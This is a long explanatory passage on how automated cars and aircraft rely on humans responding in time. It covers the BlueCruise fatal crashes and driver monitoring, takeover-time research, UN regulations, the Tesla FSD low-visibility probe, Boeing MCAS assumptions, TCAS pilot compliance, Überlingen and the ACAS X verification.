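BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, has a hands-free mode that works on certain mapped motorways. Drivers using it may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, and three people died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes from data recorded in the cars.

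The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, when the Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit. The Ford driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. Shortly before the crash, another motorist had come upon the Honda and changed lanes in time to avoid it.

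The second happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Both of those drivers died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the legal limit of 0.08, and concluded that she was probably using a phone.

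| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Gaze in the last 5 seconds | 4 s on the central screen, 1 s on the road | Towards the windscreen throughout |
| Driver-monitoring system's assessment | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
| Earlier alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
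| Forward collision warning | Unknown, because the module that logs it recorded nothing | Requested in the last 0.2 s |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | None | None |

Neither car's automation was broken. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford designed it this way because, at long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge is also dangerous. The owner's manual does not mention the cut-off. The separate automatic emergency braking system acts only when the combined radar and camera data indicate a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, that confidence was zero on a scale of 0 to 5 for the last two seconds. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions.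 Avoiding a stopped car at motorway speed at night was therefore almost entirely the driver's job, but the manual did not plainly say so.

In San Antonio, investigators found that the Ford's driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet (396 m) away, about 12 seconds before reaching it. Braking at 6 m/s², as in the earlier example, the Ford would have needed 93 m to stop. Its driver therefore had about 9 seconds to start braking, which is ample time even for someone slow to react.

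In Philadelphia, a curve limited the view to about 524 feet (160 m). At 71 mph, the same calculation leaves 2.4 seconds, almost exactly the limit in the braking example. At the posted 45 mph, it would have left more than 6 seconds. The driver may have had less than 2.4 seconds, because a car ahead of the Ford may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them. The recording is too short to show whether it did.

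### How a camera infers attention

A camera on the Mach-E's steering column films the driver's face. Software estimates head position and eye direction, and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the central screen, a side window or the windscreen. Only a gaze towards the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds more insistent sounds and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

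The camera therefore measures where the driver's eyes point, and the designer infers that the driver is paying attention to traffic. This inference failed in a different way in each crash.

Just before hitting the Honda in San Antonio, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. The glances at the road that followed each look lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the five-second timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every 5 and never receive an alert. The NTSB calculated from the alerts and gaze data that this driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

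Glances that short are of little use for spotting something unexpected. In a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), cited by the NTSB, people watched brief clips of road scenes, 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In related work where half the scenes contained a hazard, people could detect one within half a second. For drivers on an empty motorway at night, hazards are rare, as in the first study. How long drivers have looked away before the glance also matters. William Horrey and Christopher Wickens (2007) put drivers in a simulator and triggered a hazard about 2.5 seconds ahead just as they looked up from a task inside the car. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

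A stricter timer would help here. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives its top ratings only to cars whose monitoring detects when a driver's glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only after the driver looks ahead for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver would almost certainly have reached the 10-second limit before the crash.

The Philadelphia driver's eyes pointed forward throughout the last five seconds before impact. A single image taken two seconds before impact shows her hand around a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same posture in a similar car and look at a phone held in that position. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera can estimate which direction a driver is looking but not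 how far away the eyes are focused, and from its position on the steering column it couldn't see the phone.

Better cameras and software might detect the phone, but a driver can look straight at a hazard and still not react. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports a test of this on a track. Drivers supervised highly reliable automation for about half an hour, with reminders to keep them attentive. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary object, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed even though they were looking at the object. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw it but expected the car to deal with it.

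This result is a problem for any guarantee that relies on driver monitoring. A good monitoring system can provide evidence that the driver's eyes were on the road for most of the past minute, but the guarantee depends on the driver braking in time. More than a quarter of these drivers watched the road that much and still did not brake in time.

### The board's findings and what followed

On 31 March 2026 the board met and found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond, because each driver was distracted after relying too much on the automation. In the Philadelphia crash it also named the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio. The contributing factors in Philadelphia were the excessive speed and Ford's design, which let the driver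 set a cruising speed far above the limit, even in a work zone.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring detect accumulated short distractions and distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at a phone held in the driver's view of the road. It also wanted BlueCruise to have tighter limits on speeding and to operate only with automatic emergency braking switched on, which drivers could previously turn off. The board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to require all new cars with partial automation to monitor drivers effectively and record what the automation was doing before a crash. The board can only recommend these changes. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and six years later the US still has none. The European Union has required distraction warnings in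 new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Its spokesperson also called alcohol impairment a key factor, according to ArcaMax. That is true of the Philadelphia crash, but in San Antonio the person known to be drunk was in the stopped Honda, and police found no sign of intoxication in the Ford driver.

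Ford's point about defects is correct and doesn't contradict the board. The cruise control and the timer that restarted after 0.2 seconds both worked as their designers intended. The failure was in the assumption that a driver whose hands are free will keep watching closely enough to catch what the sensors miss.

The full report, which followed the meeting, contains the gaze data and the phone test. Carrier Management (2026) reported before the hearing that NHTSA was running its own investigation of BlueCruise. The Philadelphia driver is charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date in March, according to Newsday. Crashes of this type also happen with other companies' systems. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the agency opened an investigation in September 2026 into openpilot, comma.ai's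 driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11.

### From alert to stable control

When the automation does recognise its limits and asks the driver to take over, the driver has to notice the alert, look up from whatever they were doing, and move their hands and feet to the controls. Meanwhile they have to work out what is happening on the road and decide whether to brake, steer or do nothing. They then act, but need more time before they drive as steadily as usual.

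These stages overlap, and the physical ones can finish first. A driver can have both hands on the wheel and a foot on the brake before understanding why the car issued the alert. Experimenters usually define takeover time as the interval from the alert to the driver's first measurable braking or steering. This interval is easy to record, but it measures when the driver starts to respond and is a poor guide to how well they respond.

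Researchers who looked past that first movement found much longer times. In *Transition to Manual*, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads*, Linda Pipkorn, Marco Dozza and Emma Tivesten (2022) studied 30 people riding in a car that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden human driver. When the car asked them to take over, they looked first at the instrument display. They did not look at the road ahead as much as in ordinary driving until 15 seconds later. A driver who takes control after three seconds may spend the next twelve paying less attention to the road than normal.

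### Takeover times against the 2.5-second limit

The largest meta-analysis is *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, which covers 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds across the experimental conditions. Condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes.

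The average of 2.72 seconds is just over the 2.5-second limit in the braking example, so the car would hit the vehicle stopped 150 m ahead at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). The average alone is not enough to conclude that slightly better brakes or slightly longer-range sensors would solve the problem.

The spread of takeover times suggests that many drivers would not stop in time. Suppose, for illustration, that individual times follow a lognormal distribution with the meta-analysis's mean and standard deviation. The median is then 2.4 seconds, so a typical driver just manages to stop, but 47% of drivers take longer than the 2.5 seconds available. About 7% take longer than 5 seconds, by which time the car has covered the whole 150 m and hit the stopped vehicle at full speed. To include 99% of drivers, the designer would have to allow 7.7 seconds, more than three times the median.

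The curve is only a rough guide. Its standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes variation between the averages of different experimental conditions. Individual drivers vary more than those averages, so the real tail is longer. But many experiments gave drivers plenty of time, and people hurry when they see that they need to, so the median in emergencies is probably lower. The tail would still be long, and takeover times are measured only to the first touch of the brake, before full braking.

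Drivers who feel no urgency can be very slow to take over from automation. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds if the driver had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. If a car prompts the driver to take over early, before the driver can see any danger, the driver may well respond just as slowly.

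All of these figures also apply only when the car alerts the driver. In the BlueCruise crashes, the cars gave no useful warning of the stopped vehicles, and neither driver responded. No takeover-time distribution includes such cases, because researchers can record a time only for a driver who takes over.

### What the UN regulations require

Two United Nations regulations deal with the problem differently. Many countries, including those of the European Union, apply them when approving new cars, but the United States does not.

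UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over and must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds. If the driver has not responded by then, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car must also brake or swerve if a collision is imminent during the wait.

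On the illustrative curve, about one driver in 450 would need longer than 10 seconds. This matters much less than in the braking example, because the car has a fallback if the driver never responds. The regulation assumes very little about the driver, so safety depends more on the sensors detecting the need for a takeover early enough. At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 m in 10 seconds. Sudden hazards appear with too little warning for a takeover, so the automation has to handle them alone.

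UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", which provide partial (Level 2) automation. Amendments in 2025 allowed hands-free driving on motorways and manoeuvres that the system starts itself. The driver remains responsible throughout. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged, alert a driver who looks away from the road for more than five seconds, and escalate its warnings if the driver doesn't look back. If the driver still does not respond, the system must stop the car. The regulation also forbids manufacturers from describing the system in ways that mislead drivers about what it can do.

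Regulation 171 has no equivalent of the 10 seconds in Regulation 157. A supervised system may fail to detect a hazard and so give no warning, and the driver is supposed to notice and act anyway. A driver whose hands are free under Regulation 171 may therefore have to react within 2.5 seconds, while one who is allowed to watch a film under Regulation 157 gets at least 10. This difference is reasonable only if drivers keep supervising, and the experiments on vigilance and complacency suggest that many gradually stop.

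### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary streets as well as motorways, but it is only partial automation. It relies on cameras alone. Because fog, dust or low sun can blind a camera, the software includes a "degradation detection" function that is meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that in March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The system had also lost track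 of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the function, but according to the analysis, the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

NHTSA suspects that there were more such crashes, because Tesla said limits in its data made it hard to identify every crash with FSD engaged. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, agency engineers are now examining whether drivers get their alerts early enough to respond. Nine incidents among three million vehicles can't establish how often the warnings fail, particularly if the count is incomplete, but they show that a late alert can leave a driver with even less time than the 2.5 seconds of the braking example. In fog, the driver may also see the hazard no better than the camera does.

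The investigation had not produced a recall by July 2026. It is an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. On 2 July, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出"雷达拯救我们"文件* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Tesla had removed the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and silenced it. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over more slowly after a purely visual alert than after one they can hear or feel.

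## Responding to alarms as the safety analysis assumed

Airline pilots train for emergencies that most drivers never practise, and aircraft designers count on that training. When engineers assess how dangerous a failure would be, they include the crew's expected response. A failure that would destroy the aircraft if nobody acted can count as a moderate problem if they assume the crew will recognise it and respond in time.

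### The crew as a barrier

A US manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Its analysts list the ways each function can fail, describe the effects, and rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure must be. A major failure can be no more likely than "remote", and a catastrophic one must be "extremely improbable". On a scale that Feary and Roth reproduce, "remote" means at most once in 100,000 hours of operation, and "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours.

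Analysts' assumptions about how quickly a pilot will respond can determine whether an aircraft needs extra safeguards. Suppose a fault pushes an airliner's nose down. If the analysts assume that the pilot corrects this within a few seconds, the fault means extra work for the crew, and the analysts rate it as major. If they assume that the pilot might respond too late to save the aircraft, they rate the same fault as catastrophic, and the designer has to add a second sensor, a cross-check or a backup.

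Engineers can measure how often equipment fails, but the safety analysis usually assigns no failure rate to the pilot. FAA guidance lets a manufacturer assume that pilots respond correctly, provided that it designs warnings and controls to minimise crew errors. In effect, the analysis gives the correct response a probability of one. The FAA and the industry knew this was a weak point. Their joint 2002 study found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

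### MCAS and the response Boeing assumed

The NTSB wrote that report after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

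MCAS acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. One faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved it again five seconds later.

Boeing rated the possibility of MCAS running to its full authority when it shouldn't as a major hazard. It assumed that crews would readily recognise the stabiliser movement and could counter it with the ordinary flight controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would re-trim immediately to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and then trim by hand.

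The FAA flight-test guide that the NTSB quotes calls for "immediate action" but gives no time limit in seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The first MCAS movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, so a pilot who reacted after four seconds would have stopped it less than halfway through, while one who took ten would have let it finish.

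Boeing checked its assumptions in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this, so the pilots faced one clear problem without the other alerts that a real sensor failure would produce.

### What the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced

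Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were fully retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. After a short period with the flaps extended, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 more times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly. All 189 people on board died.

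A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. Those pilots also countered several MCAS movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew flew on to their destination with manual trim. Boeing was right that a crew could overcome the failure, but this crew responded more slowly than the assessment assumed.

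After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. Shortly after take-off, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's, and set off the same stall warning and conflicting readings. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS movement. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them.

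This was the step the procedure called for, but the nose was still trimmed down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold level flight. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which means the switches were probably no longer in cutout. Five seconds later MCAS acted again and the aircraft dived. If an assessment recorded only whether the crew carried out the procedure, this crew would have counted as responding correctly, at least until it restored power to the trim.

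### What the NTSB concluded and what the rules require now

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. A high sensor reading set off MCAS, the column shaker and the disagreement warnings, and the crew had to work out which procedure to follow first. None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed they would, an assumption the FAA had accepted. When the report came out, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that it examined the assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

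The board sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its MAX assessments, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and to make other manufacturers do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to notify regulators abroad, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilot response, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, the board asked for design standards for systems that show crews which action matters most, and then for a requirement to install such systems.

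The FAA lifted its grounding of the MAX in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time the angle of attack rises. Pilots now have much less to do if a sensor fails, so the aircraft's safety depends less on how fast they respond.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directs the FAA to require safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times when a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing airliner design. In August 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety, but mainly to control hidden failures that leave an aircraft one fault away from disaster. The rule sets no standard pilot response time. Other US rules require alerts that crews can understand even when several sound together, and equipment that behaves predictably and lets the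 crew intervene.

Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the aviation industry has no established document on how to validate the crew responses assumed in a safety analysis, or on what evidence is enough. Under the industry standard, analysts state the crew response they expect to each failure. A separate human-factors team justifies these expectations, sometimes with simulator trials, and each manufacturer follows its own internal process. After the MAX accidents, regulators asked two committees of SAE International to work on the problem, and by 2025 a subcommittee had begun drafting reports.

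### Five seconds and a quarter of a g

The failures that safety analysts consider are rare, so analysts seldom see how crews respond to them. Collision warnings, however, are common enough for researchers to compare the assumed response with thousands of real ones.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft once a second and calculates whether any is on a collision course. It first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. This is a spoken command such as "climb, climb", with a target vertical speed on a display. The pilot should then disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate over a data link so that one crew gets a command to climb and the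 other to descend.

To choose an advisory, the software predicts where each possible manoeuvre would take the aircraft. According to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007), the software assumes that the pilot does nothing for five seconds, then accelerates upwards or downwards at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the target vertical speed. For a simple climb, the target is 1,500 feet a minute.

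If an aircraft is in level flight 25 seconds from a collision, a pilot who responds as the safety analysis assumed climbs about 460 feet in that time. A pilot who starts five seconds later gains about 335 feet, and one who starts on time but climbs at only 500 feet a minute gains about 160. In Kuchar and Drumm's example, TCAS looks for a manoeuvre that gives at least 400 feet of separation, so either departure could reduce the separation below that target if the other aircraft flies straight on.

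### How pilots actually respond

Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar to see how pilots around Boston responded to climb advisories between June 2005 and January 2006. Only 13% responded as the software assumed, starting to climb within five seconds and reaching 1,500 feet a minute. Another 63% moved in the right direction but later or more gently. The remaining 24% moved in the opposite direction.

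Many of these pilots were probably in no danger. On a clear day around Boston, controllers often let pilots keep their distance from other traffic by eye, and a pilot who can see the other aircraft may reasonably ignore the advisory. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude. They also cite an earlier estimate that US pilots complied with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories. That estimate used a much looser test, which counted pilots as complying if they reached a vertical speed of only 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

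In a newer study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories from a year of radar recordings over the busiest part of Europe. They judged the responses by two methods. Method A checks whether the aircraft reached the required vertical speed. Method B checks whether it changed its vertical speed as much as it could have in the time, given the five-second delay and the 0.25 g acceleration.

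The choice of method changes the results considerably. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots were following it in 38% of cases by method A and 55% by method B. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, puts responses in the opposite direction at 34% by method A and 1% by method B. A pilot can respond as the software assumes and still not be climbing after eight seconds. If the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute when the command to climb comes, then after a five-second delay and three seconds at 0.25 g it has only just stopped descending. A test that looks only at the vertical speed at that moment finds no climb. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that method A counts too many responses as opposite. The airline association IATA chose method B for the monitoring dashboard it planned to offer airlines in 2025.

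Even by method B, the more lenient of the two, about 31% of pilots were following the advisory too weakly after eight seconds. Compliance with commands to climb or descend, which demand the largest changes, never exceeded 33% by either method. Pilots themselves report better compliance. *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that, in a survey of 3,800 pilots, 15% of advisories were not followed and 6% of responses were in the opposite direction. The most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft.

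On some flights, TCAS could not have given pilots a command. Michalski and Drozdowski found that over two weeks, about 0.6% of airline flights had TCAS set to point out traffic without giving commands, and another 1.4% had it out of service or switched off.

### What non-compliance costs

Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters in European airspace with and without TCAS and measured the risk of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. When both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots responded as assumed, the risk fell to about 2% of its level without TCAS. When one pilot did not respond, the risk fell only to 23%.

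These two figures are enough for a rough estimate of what happens when some pilots ignore the advisory. Suppose that each pilot independently fails to respond with probability q, and that TCAS makes no difference if neither responds. The remaining risk, as a share of the risk without TCAS, is

0.02(1 − q)² + 0.23 × 2q(1 − q) + q².

| Pilots who do not respond | Remaining risk | TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of |
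|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 15 |
| 20% | 12.6% | 8 |
| 50% | 37% | 2.7 |

With 10% of pilots not responding, at least one pilot fails to respond in 19% of encounters, and those encounters account for about three-quarters of the remaining risk. Making the software better at choosing manoeuvres for pilots who do respond would therefore reduce the risk much less than getting more pilots to respond.

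The estimate may be too pessimistic, because pilots who ignore advisories when they can see the other aircraft may well respond when they can't. But it also leaves out pilots who manoeuvre in the wrong direction, which could make it too optimistic. Londner and Moss tried to improve the estimate with a statistical model, built from about 81,000 US encounters, that varies the probability of a response with the situation. When they used it to simulate dangerous encounters, they found that the standard models, which treat all encounters alike, may underestimate the risk of collision.

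Responding late to an advisory can be more dangerous than not responding. In Kuchar and Drumm's simulations of the Global Hawk, a large military drone whose pilot on the ground receives the advisory after a delay, the risk rose sharply when the delay passed 10 to 15 seconds. With very long delays, TCAS could make a collision more likely than having no TCAS, because the drone would still be following an old command when the situation called for the opposite.

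### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Russian Tupolev 154 airliner collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS units.

Mistakes and technical problems at the air traffic control centre had let the two aircraft get too close at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS issued advisories for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL pilots followed TCAS and the Russian pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then issued advisories for the Russian crew to climb faster and the DHL crew to descend faster. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first advisories.

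TCAS can reverse its commands when a manoeuvre isn't working, and a reversal would probably have saved both aircraft, since the Russian crew was already descending. But the unit on the Russian aircraft controlled any reversal, and it was designed to predict the aircraft's path as if the crew were obeying the command to climb. It kept using that assumption while the altitude readings showed the aircraft descending, so it predicted enough separation until the last few seconds.

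After the accident, researchers funded by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that similar situations arose more than 50 times a year over Europe and might cause a collision every four years. They proposed that TCAS check whether the aircraft is moving vertically as commanded, and stop assuming that the crew is complying when it is not. They also proposed dropping a rule that blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as they were throughout the Überlingen encounter. Lincoln Laboratory tested the change on simulated encounters in which one crew did not follow its advisory. Of the encounters the change affected, it increased separation in 92%, prevented a near collision in 22% and caused one in 2%. It later became part of TCAS version 7.1.

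*Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, states that pilots must follow an advisory at once even if it contradicts air traffic control. Feary and Roth note that ten years after Überlingen, studies still found that some crews might follow the controller instead, and that in some cases they were right to. TCAS has no information about terrain, storms or aircraft without transponders, a major reason regulators certified it only to advise.

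### What the proof about ACAS X covers

Lincoln Laboratory has developed ACAS X, a successor to TCAS. It uses a table of the best advisory for each situation, which a computer works out in advance, instead of rules that engineers write by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) says the aim is to improve safety without interfering with normal flights. According to *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, the system greatly reduces nuisance alerts and has versions for airliners, helicopters and drones. Fewer needless alerts might give pilots more reason to obey the ones they get.

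In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Khalil Ghorbal, Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues worked out a safe region for each type of ACAS X advisory. A safe region is the set of relative positions and speeds from which obeying the advisory prevents a near mid-air collision. The team then used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to verify that the regions are correct, but they did not prove that the whole system prevents collisions.

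The theorem assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. It also assumes that the pilot begins the manoeuvre within a stated delay and accelerates at no less than a stated rate until the aircraft reaches its target vertical speed. An engineer can choose a longer delay, but this shrinks the safe region, because an aircraft that starts to climb later has to be further away when the advisory comes. With the usual values of five seconds and 0.25 g, few of the pilots in the Boston data would have met the assumption.

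Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with the advisories in a development version of ACAS X. They found situations in which the advisory lay outside the safe region, so a pilot who followed it might still have come too close to another aircraft. This was the most useful result for the designers, because a fault that appears even when the pilot responds perfectly is in the software. The proof can't show how often real pilots will respond as it assumes, and the radar data suggest that most of the remaining risk comes from pilots who don't.

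### Pilots who save the flight

Feary and Roth argue against seeing the crew as the weakest part of the system, despite the evidence of slow or wrong responses, because people are also a source of resilience and can improvise when something happens that nobody planned for. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents, no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction.

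The figures cover only incidents that ended well, so they can't be used to work out how often pilots succeed. Researchers have studied human error much more than human success, and Neogi and colleagues regard the lack of data on success as an obstacle to designing machines that could take over the pilot's role. But the figures show that the hazard assessment leaves out some of what pilots contribute, because an analyst can credit pilots only for responding to failures listed in the assessment.

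Pilots can be good at improvising but still unreliable as a barrier that has to work within seconds. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had time to see the pattern, try the switches and try them again. An assessment that requires a correct response within four seconds leaves no time for this. Designers can make use of pilots' ability to improvise by ensuring that failures develop slowly enough for pilots to diagnose them.

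Airlines and manufacturers have nevertheless considered flying with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, commissioned a study of both, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations – Single Pilot Operations*, which finished in 2025. It concluded that with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that a lone pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. The lone pilot might become incapacitated or fall asleep, would have nobody to cross-check their actions, and would need to leave the controls to use the toilet. The resting pilot, if woken to help, would need time to become fully alert.

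A second pilot adds less protection than if the two pilots' errors were independent, because both hear the same alarms and see many of the same displays. Whatever confuses one may well confuse the other, as probably happened on the MAX. If each misread 10% of failures, both would misread more than the 1% expected from independent errors. A second pilot helps most with problems that affect one person alone, such as illness or sleep, which are prominent in EASA's list.

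Electric air taxis may carry a single pilot from the start. Neogi and colleagues point out that this pilot will have more help from automation but no copilot, and that long airline experience can't provide the data on crew responses that a hazard assessment needs. Manufacturers will have to get that data from new experiments.

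## Steering or flying together with the automation

A pilot who obeys a collision warning flies the manoeuvre alone, but in a car with lane centring, the driver and an electric motor may both be turning the steering column at the same time. The designer has to decide how the car responds to both commands.

### Four ways of combining two commands

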